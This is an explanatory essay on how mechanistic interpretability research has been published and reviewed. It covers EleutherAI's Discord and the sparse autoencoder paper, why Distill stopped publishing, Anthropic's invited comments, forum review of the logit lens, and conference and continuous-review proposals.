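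The Open Source Mechanistic Interpretability Slack is more practical. Researchers go there for help with TransformerLens and SAELens, two widely used code libraries for studying the insides of language models. Newcomers can ask for help fixing a broken script, a kind of request that EleutherAI's rules discouraged.

### A result from a public server

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) lists EleutherAI as an affiliation for three of its five authors. The paper addresses a problem that *Zoom In* had described in an image classifier, where a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. If so, each feature is a direction that involves many neurons, and researchers have to find those directions.

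The team used a sparse autoencoder. It takes x, a list of activations from one layer of a language model, and computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of M is one direction. Multiplying M by x measures how strongly the activations point along each direction, b shifts these values, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The result, c, lists how active each feature is. The second line adds up the directions in proportion to those activities, to give x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts M and b to reduce

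‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up all the activities in c and multiplies the sum by α, a number the researcher chooses. This penalty favours explanations that use few features. Suppose x has length 2 and lies exactly halfway between two perpendicular directions. To rebuild x from those two, the autoencoder needs an activity of about 1.41 for each, and the penalty is about 2.83α. If M also contains a direction along x, one activity of 2 is enough, and the penalty is 2α.

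Most of the experiments used Pythia-70M, whose layers pass along lists of 512 numbers. The autoencoder had 1,024 features, twice the length of each list. Training an autoencoder took less than an hour on a single graphics processor, so a small group without company backing could try many versions.

Nobody could read thousands of features by hand, so the team used a scoring method from OpenAI. GPT-4 wrote a short description of each feature based on passages that strongly activated it. GPT-3.5 then used only that description to predict how active the feature would be on other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 meant perfect prediction and 0 meant the description was useless.

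The team published the results for the first five features in one layer, in no meaningful order. A feature for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. On average, the features scored well above single neurons, random directions and two standard statistical methods in the early layers. By the fifth of the six layers they scored about the same as the better statistical method, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. The team suspected that features near the output are easier to describe by what they make the model predict, which the scoring method doesn't measure.

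They also tested whether the features affect the model's behaviour. Given a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to the store and Alice gives a snack to someone, a language model should predict "Bob". The team ran a larger model, Pythia-410M, on the same sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", then copied some of the resulting feature values into the run on the original sentence to push the prediction towards "Vanessa". Moving the prediction a given distance took fewer changes than with principal component analysis, which describes data by its main directions of variation. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage.

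Some features were very specific. One was active only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next, as in "let's". Two others responded to the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't". The team had looked for these examples, so they don't show what a typical feature is like.

The autoencoders also lost a good deal of information. When the team replaced one layer's activations with the reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, which is roughly the difference between choosing among 25 equally likely next words and choosing among 40. The method worked less well on the neurons inside each layer, where many features never became active. When the team varied α, no setting clearly struck the best balance between sparsity and accuracy, which suggests that there may be no single correct list of features.

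### How far the paper came from EleutherAI's server

The idea came from the company Conjecture, which had shown in an interim report that a simple sparse autoencoder could recover known features from artificial data. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2023), who had also tried the method on a tiny language model, described further work from January and February 2023 in *Minor sparse coding update*. Conjecture's code was private, so nobody outside the company could build on it directly.

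Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs rewrote it. In *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, they published code that anyone could use and invited others to get in touch. They were preparing for MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and the researcher Adam Shai had already replicated the toy result.

About two weeks later, Cunningham posted *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*. The pair had trained a miniature language model for nine hours on four gaming graphics cards and found that autoencoders of different sizes learned many of the same features. Cunningham invited readers who wanted to follow or contribute to "join us on our EleutherAI thread" and asked for a few thousand dollars to pay for the automated scoring.

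That post thanks Robert Huben for extensive comments. Huben had also traced an odd diagonal pattern in the earlier results to the way the code scaled the penalty. By September, he was a co-author of the paper, as was Lee Sharkey of the original Conjecture team, who had answered questions and commented along the way. The paper thanks OpenAI for credits to run the scoring and CoreWeave for computing supplied through EleutherAI. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version, appeared at the ICLR conference with Huben as first author.

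The open invitation and the donated computing are better evidence of the server's role than the affiliations, because the server had no formal membership and anyone on it could call themselves part of EleutherAI. The project also used EleutherAI's models and text collection, but anyone could have downloaded those without visiting Discord.

It is much less clear that the server brought the team together. Cunningham and Riggs were already working together when they posted the invitation, and they don't explain how they met each other or Aidan Ewart, the third main researcher. Huben wrote about the project on a personal blog in June and may have found it through the online forum LessWrong, where Cunningham posted the update. The project also wasn't purely volunteer work, since MATS supported Cunningham, and Riggs and Huben had grants from funders concerned with AI risk.

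*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions*, the LessWrong post announcing the paper, describes four months of work by three main researchers, which is the size of an ordinary academic project. Most of the server's thousands of members did no more than watch. Some of the useful criticism came from outside Discord. A LessWrong reader complained that the paper had no related work section and listed seven academic papers the team might have missed. The revised version has one and cites three of the seven.

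The Discord server may have mattered more after the paper came out. The team kept discussing the research in a public channel, #unsupervised-interp, and offered to talk to anyone who wanted to apply the method. When Logan Riggs posted a list of unfinished ideas for others to take up, one reader offered to join through Discord. Anthropic published its own, more detailed study that October, so other researchers would probably have developed sparse autoencoders anyway. But Cunningham and colleagues had already given people outside the companies working code for models they could download.

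### The servers in 2025 and 2026

EleutherAI still runs mainly on its public Discord server. The server had over 22,000 members in 2023, but as of December 2026, EleutherAI lists only 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. EleutherAI still asks people who are there to learn about AI research to "primarily observe".

By 2025, people with no research experience kept arriving at EleutherAI and offering to help, and the group had no good way to bring them in. After a conversation in the #off-topic channel, members decided to organize a month of mentored projects. They announced it that July as the Summer of Open Science and later renamed it the Summer of Open AI Research. "Open AI" here means open research, not the company OpenAI.

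In its May 2026 retrospective, EleutherAI reported that the organizers had no budget and expected about 100 applications for the 12 projects. They received more than 500 in two weeks and accepted 142 people. Two projects stopped after the first week, but 99 participants, or 70%, were still active at the end of August. This is good for unpaid online work, and the organizers expected a lower figure the next time. A fixed end date and a mentor probably help prevent the attrition that Phang and colleagues had described, but a month also gives people little time to lose interest.

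The programme produced at least four papers, mostly at conference workshops, and for most of the participants involved it was their first publication. The four papers list 27 authors, some of whom were probably mentors, so fewer than one in five of the people accepted to the programme had a published paper by then. The papers cover piano music, audio compression, the spatial reasoning of image models, and a way to reduce false statements by language models. Only the last has much to do with interpretability. Participants who finished told the organizers they were satisfied, and some credited the programme with a job or a fellowship. The retrospective doesn't include the views of the 43 who dropped out.

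Interpretability had a larger place in the second edition. The page for the five-week programme, EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research*, lists nine interpretability projects for 2026, alongside projects on other subjects. Some required six hours a week and others as many as 30. Several involved sparse autoencoders. In one of these, one or two newcomers would train several autoencoders on the same Pythia model from different random starting points and check whether they find the same features. Two earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions about this, and the answer affects how far researchers can treat the features as part of the model itself. A newcomer could work on the question with a small open model and a mentor on Discord, but first had to be accepted to the programme, which had rejected more than 70% of applicants the year before.

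## Why did Distill stop publishing?

Distill's volunteers burned out about a year before EleutherAI's server went quiet. On 2 July 2021, Distill's editors announced a one-year hiatus that they might extend indefinitely, and the journal hasn't accepted submissions since. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted the announcement, which is mostly an argument against running Distill as a journal.

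Distill was near its busiest when it stopped publishing, although Kent Anderson had thought in 2018 that it was losing momentum. The editors grouped articles into an issue for each month in which any appeared. Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* lists issues for three months of 2018, six of 2019, ten of 2020 and each of the first five months of 2021. The last issue came out in September 2021, after the announcement, because the editors had promised to finish with papers already under review.

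### The theory the editors gave up

Distill's founders meant the journal to turn unusual work into publications that employers recognized. In their 2018 editorial, its editors still thought it helped mainly by "legitimizing non-traditional research artifacts" and by showing what was possible. By 2021, they no longer believed that it helped by legitimizing such work.

Distill stopped publishing partly because its editors had come to think that open-minded institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones were not swayed by a journal like Distill. Olah gave the same explanation in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, apparently recorded before the announcement. He said that only a fairly small group of institutions fell far enough between the two for the journal to make a big difference.

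The editors offered no figures for this. They relied on their impressions of how universities treat unusual work both when they founded Distill and when they closed it, though the later impressions drew on four years of experience. Fred Hohman, Matthew Conlen and two colleagues published *Communicating with Interactive Articles* in Distill, and a chapter with the same title appears in Conlen's dissertation, *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles* (2021). A university therefore accepted the work towards a doctorate, but this single case doesn't settle much, because the university might have done so without the journal.

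Olah's own career suggests that outside approval can matter. Early on, he won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave him $100,000 to work on whatever he liked. He told 80,000 Hours that the money mattered less than the fellowship's effect on the adults in his life, who accepted his plans once somebody else had backed them. Hiring committees may not respond as families do, though, and a new journal has less prestige than a famous fellowship.

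The editors' other reason has better support. They had come to think that the main obstacles were the effort a Distill article takes and the rare combination of scientific and design skill it needs. In the interview, Olah supposed that a tutorial brings as much credit as an ordinary paper but takes five times the work. A researcher who cares about credit should still write the paper, because the tutorial brings only a fifth as much credit per hour. Olah concluded that people who write such articles do it because they badly want to.

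Others describe the same shortage of skills. According to Stack Overflow's *The interactive news platform for everyone* (2019), interactive journalism requires the skills of a journalist, a data scientist, a programmer and an interface designer, and few people have all four. Oderinwale thinks each Distill article needed a subject specialist, a web developer and a visualization expert.

The editors claim only that more credit would not have produced many more articles. Credit could still have mattered. A researcher with the skills may need a publication to justify the time, and people were clearly submitting articles in 2020.

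They also thought Distill had done some good by mentoring authors, providing a template that many people used elsewhere, encouraging a community, and attracting people who wrote excellent articles themselves. None of this strictly requires a journal. But many authors presumably met their mentors by submitting an article, and without a journal they would have needed another way to find them.

### Mentoring and judging the same authors

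The 2018 policy was meant to free the editors from coaching authors whose work they also had to judge, but in 2021 they wrote that every article still took significant work. They had also concluded that a journal is a poor way to provide mentoring. A mentor should start early, work with someone who shares their interests, and take on only as many people as they can help, but a journal editor works with whoever submits, often after the author has settled the article's basic structure.

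Some editors did so much work on papers that authors offered to make them co-authors. This would have been a fair reward for tens of hours of work, but a co-author can't also judge the paper independently. If another editor took over the decision, the journal would still be publishing another article by its own staff.

*The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* may show how Distill's editors became coauthors. In a blog post about writing the article, Greydanus described working with Olah and others on the editorial team, and the article lists Olah as its second author. Greydanus called the experience "Type 2 fun", which is uncomfortable at the time. Eighteen months later, he helped draft the announcement that Distill would stop publishing.

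### The dispute over editors' own articles

Critics saw articles by editors as a sign of corruption. Olah told 80,000 Hours that he hadn't appreciated how political running a journal could get, and admitted that the close ties between editors and authors looked incestuous from outside.

Distill's list of articles shows how common the practice was. Leaving out the two editorials and counting each thread once, it has 30 entries, and 13 of them name Olah, Shan Carter or Arvind Satyanarayan, the three editors in 2018, as an author. The share fell over time:

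| Period | Entries | With one of the three as an author |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the August 2018 editorial | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| After it | 18 | 5 (28%) |

The fall would look smaller if the nine articles in the Circuits thread were counted separately, and the other authors may include some later editors. Still, the journal had come to depend less on its founders' writing, as the editors had hoped in 2018.

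Distill's editors wrote that this suspicion had led them to hold back several of their own articles that they thought readers would value. They regarded such articles as one of the good things about the journal, since each took an immense effort. They also suspected that satisfied readers who stayed silent outnumbered the critics, though nobody can check this. They concluded that a structure may be bad if it makes a public good look corrupt.

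Independent acting editors already made the decisions on these papers, but Distill's own editors chose those acting editors, so readers still had some reason to be suspicious. Not every outsider objected. Stephen Downes, who writes about online education, replied to Anderson that Distill was already taken seriously and that other scholarly publications, not Distill, needed to change.

Distill's rules allowed it to publish invited pieces without peer review if it marked them clearly. As a simpler remedy, the editors could have published their own articles this way, without claiming that an independent judge had approved them. They would have lost some academic credit, but by 2021 they no longer thought the credit Distill provided was worth much. They don't discuss this option in the announcement.

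### Burnout

After more than one volunteer burned out, the editors blamed the journal's structure as well as individual circumstances. They attributed the burnout to conflicting goals and unattainable standards. They wanted to mentor people they might have to reject, and to write beautiful articles for a journal that was supposed to be independent of them. On early articles, a volunteer often spent 50 hours or more on improvements, about as much work as writing a short article, and readers never saw who had done it. The editors had no clear idea of how much help they owed an author, so they always felt they were falling short.

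The explanation is plausible, but it comes from exhausted people looking back, and they don't say how many volunteers burned out or when. Much of it would apply to any journal whose unpaid editors rework the articles they receive. Such editors will struggle to reject work they helped write, and authors will underestimate how much the editors do.

Other problems were more specific to Distill. Unlike most journals, it needed editors who could design interactive graphics, and it had so few authors to draw on that its editors wrote a sizable share of its papers. It also existed mainly to change what universities count as research, so it would lose its purpose if its editors decided that this couldn't be done. Machine learning could support a conventional journal. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) published 10 papers in 2002 and 290 in 2021.

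### Why they didn't hand it over

The editors considered finding successors. They decided against it because they thought much of Distill's value lay in showing a "weird and idiosyncratic vision" of scientific publishing, and they wanted to preserve it in its original form. They preferred a finished collection of good articles to a longer one with weaker editing. Anyone who wanted to continue in the same style could use the open-source template.

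The editors also thought that carrying on half-heartedly would do harm. Review had become slow and much like review at any other journal, so authors waited months for a service of doubtful value. People who argued for new machine learning journals often cited Distill as a model, although its editors no longer believed in that model. Others might adopt the same standards without knowing that a dedicated team handling only a few articles had been unable to keep meeting them.

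The editors' last worry was that Distill's existence kept others from starting a similar journal and perhaps running it better. If many people had been holding back for that reason, a replacement should have appeared after the hiatus began, but Oderinwale still saw none in April 2025, almost four years later. This counts against the worry and fits the editors' other claim, that effort was the real obstacle. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because Distill was only on hiatus, and a potential founder in late 2021 could reasonably have expected it to return the next summer.

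### Whether the founding of Anthropic played a part

Distill went on hiatus about seven months after Olah left OpenAI. He led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, then left with some colleagues to help start a new AI lab, according to the introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview. That lab was Anthropic, which he co-founded.

Olah doesn't give the move as a reason in the interview, and the editors don't mention their employers in the announcement. They thank people who helped them as they struggled with the decision "over the last few years", so they had been considering it since well before Anthropic existed. Distill had also kept publishing after an earlier move. All three editors worked at Google in 2018, and by March 2020 Olah and Carter were at OpenAI, where they worked on Distill articles during the journal's busiest year.

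A new company must have left Olah less spare time, and the editors wrote that stopping would free their energy for new projects. The company therefore probably contributed to Distill's closure, but no source confirms this. Anthropic's researchers wrote on the *Transformer Circuits Thread* website that they would previously have submitted their work to Distill, and were publishing it themselves because Distill was on hiatus. This is some evidence against the more cynical idea that they wanted a venue of their own.

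### A similar magazine

The Parametric Press, an online magazine of interactive articles about science and society, edited its articles differently. *Launching the Parametric Press* (Conlen and Hohman, 2019) reports that 34 people or teams proposed articles for the first issue. The editors accepted seven and published six in May 2019. They asked for ideas instead of finished articles, then spent about three months helping the authors with writing, design and code. They paid each author $500 to $1,000.

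The magazine's editors made their main decision before they started helping authors, which largely avoided the conflict that had troubled Distill and let them decide in advance how many authors they could support. Readers responded well, with about 150,000 views in the first few months.

Even so, the magazine, which Stack Overflow had described as yearly, seems to have stopped after its second issue, on climate change. According to The Parametric Press' *About Us* page, a donation from the publisher O'Reilly Media made each issue possible. The editors don't say there why no third issue followed, or whether the magazine has closed. Money may have run out, or the editors may have moved on, since Conlen finished a doctorate in 2021. Conlen writes in the dissertation that interactive articles are difficult and costly to produce, but its abstract doesn't connect this with the end of the magazine.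 The comparison suggests that separating selection from mentoring isn't enough to keep such a venue going, but it can't show what would be enough, because the editors gave no reason for stopping.

Small publications sometimes stop publishing without formally closing. The interactive fiction magazine sub-Q, for example, began an indefinite hiatus after its August 2020 issue, five years after it first published, and left its archive online.

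### Could Distill have survived?

Paid staff are the obvious missing remedy. Writing in The Scholarly Kitchen in 2018, Anderson recommended a management layer, and Oderinwale later proposed grants and other institutional support. The workload doesn't look impossible to fund, and donors had already promised $125,000 for a prize. Ten articles a year, each needing 50 hours of an editor's help, would take 500 hours, less than a third of a full-time job. At 80 hours each, the top of the range the editors gave in 2018, they would take less than half. Rejected submissions and administration would add to this, but one or two salaries might have covered everything.

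Two paid staff could have split the work, with one coaching authors and the other judging their articles. They would have been hard to hire because they needed research experience, design skill and a taste for this kind of article, and someone with all three could probably earn more at an AI company. The people who were already exhausted would also have had to train them. In the announcement, the editors don't mention paying anyone, so it is unclear whether they ever looked for funding.

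A narrower service is a less convincing remedy because Distill partly tried it with the 2018 policy, and its editors still burned out. They could have gone further and published only discussion articles, which critics can contribute to without learning graphic design. In 2021 they still thought journal-like organizations had a role in a few cases, but Distill's list has no new discussion articles after that.

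The 2018 plan also included recruiting new editors. The editors called a larger team one of the most important conditions for long-term success, but wanted only people "deeply aligned with Distill's unusual values and mission". The best candidates had already written for the journal, and Distill invited some of them to join. Those who accepted and kept writing increased the number of articles by editors, so recruiting eased the workload but strengthened the complaint about corruption.

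An outside team would have avoided that, at least at first. Conlen and Hohman, for example, had run a magazine of interactive articles and published in Distill, though nobody reports asking them or knows whether they would have agreed. The founders objected that the journal would lose its character under successors. Wanting to preserve that character was reasonable for people who had built the journal without pay, but it leaves open whether a less distinctive Distill could have lasted.

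## What replaced Distill's peer review?

No journal like Distill took its place. After July 2021, interpretability researchers mostly published on their own websites, forums and preprint servers, which didn't require peer review. Many also submitted their work to conferences. Other researchers still checked much of this work, but how thoroughly depended on who was interested and had time.

### Invited comments on Anthropic's papers

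Anthropic's interpretability team has published its own papers on the Transformer Circuits Thread website since December 2021. No outside editor decides what appears there. For some papers, the team invites outside researchers to comment and publishes their comments below the paper, sometimes adding its replies. The team took this idea partly from Distill's 2019 discussion article.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) did this for *Toy Models of Superposition*. They wanted to know whether superposition really occurs, that is, whether a network can represent more features than it has neurons. They trained very small networks to compress a list of invented features into a shorter list of numbers and then recover the original:

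h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the features' values, each between 0 and 1, and h is the shorter list. W holds the weights, b is a list of constants, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, counting errors more heavily on features the team marked as important.

Suppose the network must store two features in one number, h. With weights of 1 and −1 and no constants, h is x₁ − x₂, and the network recovers the first feature from h and the second from −h. If the features are 0.8 and 0, h is 0.8 and the output is 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If they are 0.8 and 0.5, h is 0.3 and the output is 0.3 and 0, so both values are wrong. The method therefore works well when the two features are rarely active together.

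The trained networks behaved accordingly. When the features were always active, a network with room for five numbers kept the five most important features and ignored the rest. When the features were mostly zero, it stored extra ones by letting them overlap.

The team invited comments from people it had already discussed preliminary results with. At least five outside researchers or groups, including staff at OpenAI, DeepMind and the AI safety lab Redwood Research, reported reproducing some of the findings. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI found the results "surprisingly easy to replicate".

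Some commenters also found something new. Tom McGrath of DeepMind worked out the exact average error for two features and one number, leaving out the constants. This revealed a solution missing from the paper, in which both weights are about 0.71 and the network outputs the average of the two features for each. For 0.8 and 0.5 it gives 0.65 twice, which is much closer than 0.3 and 0. For 0.8 and 0 it gives 0.4 twice, which is worse than the first method. The new solution is better when both features are important and usually active. Elhage and colleagues replied that they hadn't realized this could happen with uncorrelated features.

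"Toy Models of Superposition" includes a comment from Kshitij Sachan, an intern at Redwood, who reported that the conditions for superposition change considerably if another activation function replaces ReLU. The authors replied that Redwood's analysis had significantly advanced their understanding.

These comments are good evidence that the calculations were right. They provide little evidence about whether large language models also use superposition, because the repeated experiments used only toy models. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks.

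In one comment, Adam Jermyn and Evan Hubinger, working with a co-author of the paper, described a way to train toy models in which each neuron represented a single feature. They suggested that, at least in some cases, this might not reduce performance. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which Jermyn co-authored, concluded that the approach would not work for language models. Forcing networks to use very few neurons at a time removed superposition, but single neurons still had several meanings.

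Their explanation uses one neuron that is either on or off. There are four equally common features, each followed by a different word, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right word. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model can give the right word a probability of 1 a quarter of the time, but otherwise has to split the probability among three words. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to the first two features, the model always splits the probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features. Toy models are trained on squared error, which doesn't necessarily have this effect, so the comment could be right about them and still mislead people about language models. The team discovered the problem through its own later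 experiments.

Readers could check *Toy Models of Superposition* without being invited to review it. Anthropic had released code for a few of the figures, and in spring 2024 one reader set out to replicate every plot and published the results as *Toy Models of Superposition – Code Companion* (2024).

### Unfinished work in public

Anthropic's team also publishes short updates on work that it may never turn into a paper. The April *Circuits Updates* (2024) asked readers to treat the results "like those of a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments" at a lab meeting. A later note on the *Transformer Circuits Thread* repeated the request and asked readers to have low confidence in all the claims.

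In the April update, the team described how it had changed its training of sparse autoencoders and admitted that it hadn't tested every change separately. It also proposed a new kind of autoencoder whose features were meant to have few effects on the model's output as well as few causes. In a brief test, these features seemed about as good as the usual ones. The team didn't expect to return to the idea for some months and suggested that somebody else might try it. A conference would probably have rejected either item as a paper, but both could save other researchers time.

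The public updates sometimes review other groups' work too. The April issue discusses a study by Marks, Rager and colleagues, who built circuits from autoencoder features and added extra parts for what the autoencoders failed to reconstruct. Anthropic's reviewers raised the kind of precise objection a good referee makes: with this method, an autoencoder with no features at all would produce a very simple circuit, made entirely of these extra parts, that would be hard to interpret.

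OpenAI later adopted a similar practice. *Hello World*, the first post on the company's alignment blog, describes the blog as a "lab notebook" for ideas too early or too narrow for a full paper.

Labels like these show how much the authors trust a result, but not whether it is correct. Others can easily leave the labels out when they cite the work.

### The forums and the logit lens

The Alignment Forum opened in 2018 for research on making AI systems act as people intend. Its posts also appear on LessWrong, a larger forum. In a passage quoted on the EA Forum, the Alignment Forum's founders said that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but that they now preferred a forum because it allowed "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review".

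Posts appear without peer review, though LessWrong's moderators check new users' first posts and only approved members can post directly to the Alignment Forum. Readers vote, comment, or reply with their own posts. Authors often begin with an "epistemic status", a note on how much to trust the post. In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, a follow-up to the toy models paper, Roe and Goldstein wrote that they had spent about 30 hours on the post and were not confident in its findings.

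Comments can work much like a referee's report. When Conjecture researchers posted their interim report on sparse autoencoders, readers questioned how the team had generated its artificial data. Sharkey, a co-author, replied in the thread and admitted to being "a bit less confident" in the method because of two of the comments. Later readers could see both the objections and the reply.

The logit lens is a more important case because it became a standard tool. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist posted it on LessWrong in 2020. It shows what a language model would predict if it stopped partway through its calculation.

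At each layer, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, for every word it has read. After the last layer, it multiplies this list by a large table of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every word that could come next. The logit lens applies the same matrix earlier. In the notation of *LLM Microscope* (2025), the scores at layer ℓ are

z_ℓ = W_U h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the hidden state at that layer and W_U is the unembedding matrix. For the text "The capital of France is", a researcher might see unrelated words in the early layers, then the names of several cities, and finally "Paris". The method needs no training and only one extra multiplication per layer.

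The logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2, but nostalgebraist reported in 2021 that it revealed little about GPT-Neo, a family of models from EleutherAI. As a partial remedy, nostalgebraist proposed running the hidden state through the model's final layer before applying the unembedding matrix.

Belrose and colleagues (2023) found more failures of the logit lens while preparing *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top guess in more than half the layers was often the word the model had just read, which is rarely a sensible next word. On a GPT-Neo model, it favoured certain words until nearly the last layer, regardless of the model's final prediction.

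This probably happens because early layers don't store information in a form that the unembedding matrix can decode. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a layer that records a word's position in directions that don't affect the matrix's output. Applying the matrix there produces gibberish even if the layer contains useful information.

Belrose and colleagues added a small translator for each layer:

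z_ℓ = W_U (A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

They left the language model unchanged and trained only A_ℓ, a table of weights, and b_ℓ, a list of constants. The training brings the lens's probabilities closer to the model's final ones by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

KL = Σ p_final(w) × ln[p_final(w) / p_lens(w)]

The sum covers every possible next word w, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. If the model gives two words 90% and 10%, and the lens gives them 50% each, the divergence is about 0.37.

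The tuned lens gave much better predictions than the logit lens on a version of BLOOM with 560 million parameters. This held with and without nostalgebraist's remedy of keeping the final layer, so the two improvements are separate.

As with probes, it can be hard to tell what the translator's output shows about the model. If the translator gets "Paris" from an early layer, the model may already have reached that answer. Or the translator may have learned that a mention of France and its capital usually leads to "Paris", and made the connection before the model did. *Agentic Large Language Models* takes the tuned lens as evidence that facts often emerge much earlier in a network than the logit lens suggests. That may be right, but the lens's accuracy alone can't prove it.

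Researchers still use both the plain logit lens and the tuned lens. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) uses the plain logit lens for one of its analyses and reports that switching to the tuned lens made little difference in an exploratory check on 100 prompts. The check used a single training run, so it shows only that the plain lens was probably good enough for that analysis.

The forum did well at letting someone without a laboratory or a journal's approval publish a useful idea and then publicly report where it failed. The correction, in the tuned lens paper, came only about two and a half years after the original post, partly because the project at EleutherAI had stalled before Nora Belrose took it over. No editor was responsible for finding someone to test the logit lens on more models, so that work did not happen until someone volunteered.

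### The return to conferences

From 2023, papers presented as mechanistic interpretability also appeared at large machine learning conferences, and in 2024 ICML hosted the first workshop devoted to the subject. Unlike people who leave friendly comments, conference reviewers are chosen by the organizers, don't need the authors' goodwill, and can recommend rejection.

Workshop papers get lighter review and usually don't count as formal publications, so authors can present early results, hear objections in person, and submit a fuller version to a conference later. Workshops suit the small findings that Distill's editors had hoped to publish in threads, though the quality of the papers varies.

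Many papers passed through several of these venues. For example, the sparse autoencoder study by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues went from public posts to a preprint and then to ICLR. The LessWrong reader's complaint about missing related work probably improved the final version.

Conference review has its own failures. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two papers that passed peer review but gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later showed that each was partly right, but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison of their conclusions.

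Small choices of method can cause this. Lan and colleagues discuss activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on an original prompt and on an altered one, then copies the activation of one component, k, from the first run into the second. The effect is

Δ(k) = F(altered run with k copied in) − F(altered run)

where F measures how strongly the model favours the right answer. F could be the answer's raw score or its probability, and the two can rank components differently. Suppose a model has only two possible answers. Copying component A raises the raw scores of both by 3, while copying component B raises only the right answer's score, by 2. By raw score, A matters more. But A leaves the probabilities unchanged because it helps both answers equally, so by probability only B matters. A reviewer has to read the methods closely, or rerun the experiment, to notice that a conclusion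 depends on such a choice.

### The case for and against informal review

The venues differ mainly in who picks the critics and what those critics can do.

| Venue | Who chooses the critics | Can they stop publication? | What readers can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distill | The editors | Yes, by persuading an editor | Reviews of published articles |
| Transformer Circuits Thread | The authors | No | Comments and replies on some papers |
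| LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | The critics themselves | No | Comments, votes and later posts |
| Machine learning conferences | The organizers | Yes, by persuading the committee | The decision and, at some conferences, the reviews |

Supporters of informal review point out that it is fast and attracts people who care about the answer. A reader can object to a forum post as soon as it appears, while a conference takes months to reach a decision. Interested readers may also work much harder than assigned reviewers. For example, several groups reran the experiments in *Toy Models* because they wanted to build on them. But that paper took few resources to replicate and came from a well-known team. A newcomer's post may get no useful comments, whereas a conference normally finds reviewers even for an obscure paper.

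Its critics worry about missed prior work. *Toy Models* has a long section on related research in neuroscience, mathematics and machine learning, but readers pointed out more connections after publication. Elhage and colleagues publicly corrected the omission by adding a brief overview, and admitted that they didn't understand this research well enough to review it in detail. A referee from one of those fields might have raised the connections before publication. This omission was fairly harmless, but similar gaps elsewhere led to a wider quarrel with academic researchers.

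Authors who choose their own critics may choose sympathetic ones. The people Anthropic invited had seen the work early, and several had follow-up projects under way. Someone who thought toy models were a waste of time was less likely to be invited. This matters more for judgments about whether the question was worth asking or whether the evidence supports the larger claim than it does for replications, because an experiment gives the same result whether or not the person running it likes the authors.

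Independent critics were also scarce because the field was small. In April 2024, Anthropic's team estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability, 17 of them on that team. An editor seeking reviewers for an Anthropic paper would have had to rule out about a third of the full-time specialists, though academics and part-time researchers could have filled some of the gap.

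Useful comments are also easy to lose. Lan and colleagues note that a correction may be deep in a Discord server, in a deleted Twitter thread, or in private messages. A reader who finds the original paper has no reliable way to learn of the correction. Anthropic's practice of printing comments below a paper helps readers find those comments, but not ones made elsewhere.

### Reviewing in 2026

Barez and colleagues' November 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability colours the representative citations in its overview of methods, using orange for formally published work and green for research that has not been peer reviewed. A newcomer can therefore see which methods rest on papers that no conference or journal has accepted.

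The colours show a paper's status, which is only a rough guide to how well anybody has checked it. A self-published paper that five groups have replicated gets the same colour as a blog post that nobody has tested. The two conflicting papers that Lan and colleagues describe would both be orange.

In June 2026, Lan and colleagues called for "continuous reviewing", in which researchers keep adding to a paper's record after publication. A shared website would collect replications, failed experiments, criticisms and extensions too small to justify their own paper. Researchers would use this record to develop guidelines, and a tracking system would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If a later study undermined one experiment, readers could see which claims depended on it.

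Some of the proposed guidelines are simple. To guard against hand-picked examples, an auditor would check that the authors had tested random ones and reported the cases that failed. Another is to run the method on an untrained model and confirm that it stops giving sensible results, a test that several saliency maps failed in 2018. Lan and colleagues don't want people to treat the guidelines as proof of quality, and think nobody should rely on the system until researchers have tried it.

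The main difficulty, as the proposal acknowledges, is getting people to contribute. Similar sites, such as alphaXiv, have struggled with this. The proposal is clearer about how to organize criticism than about why busy researchers would write it. It shares several authors with the survey by Barez and colleagues, so the two aren't independent signs of demand for reform.

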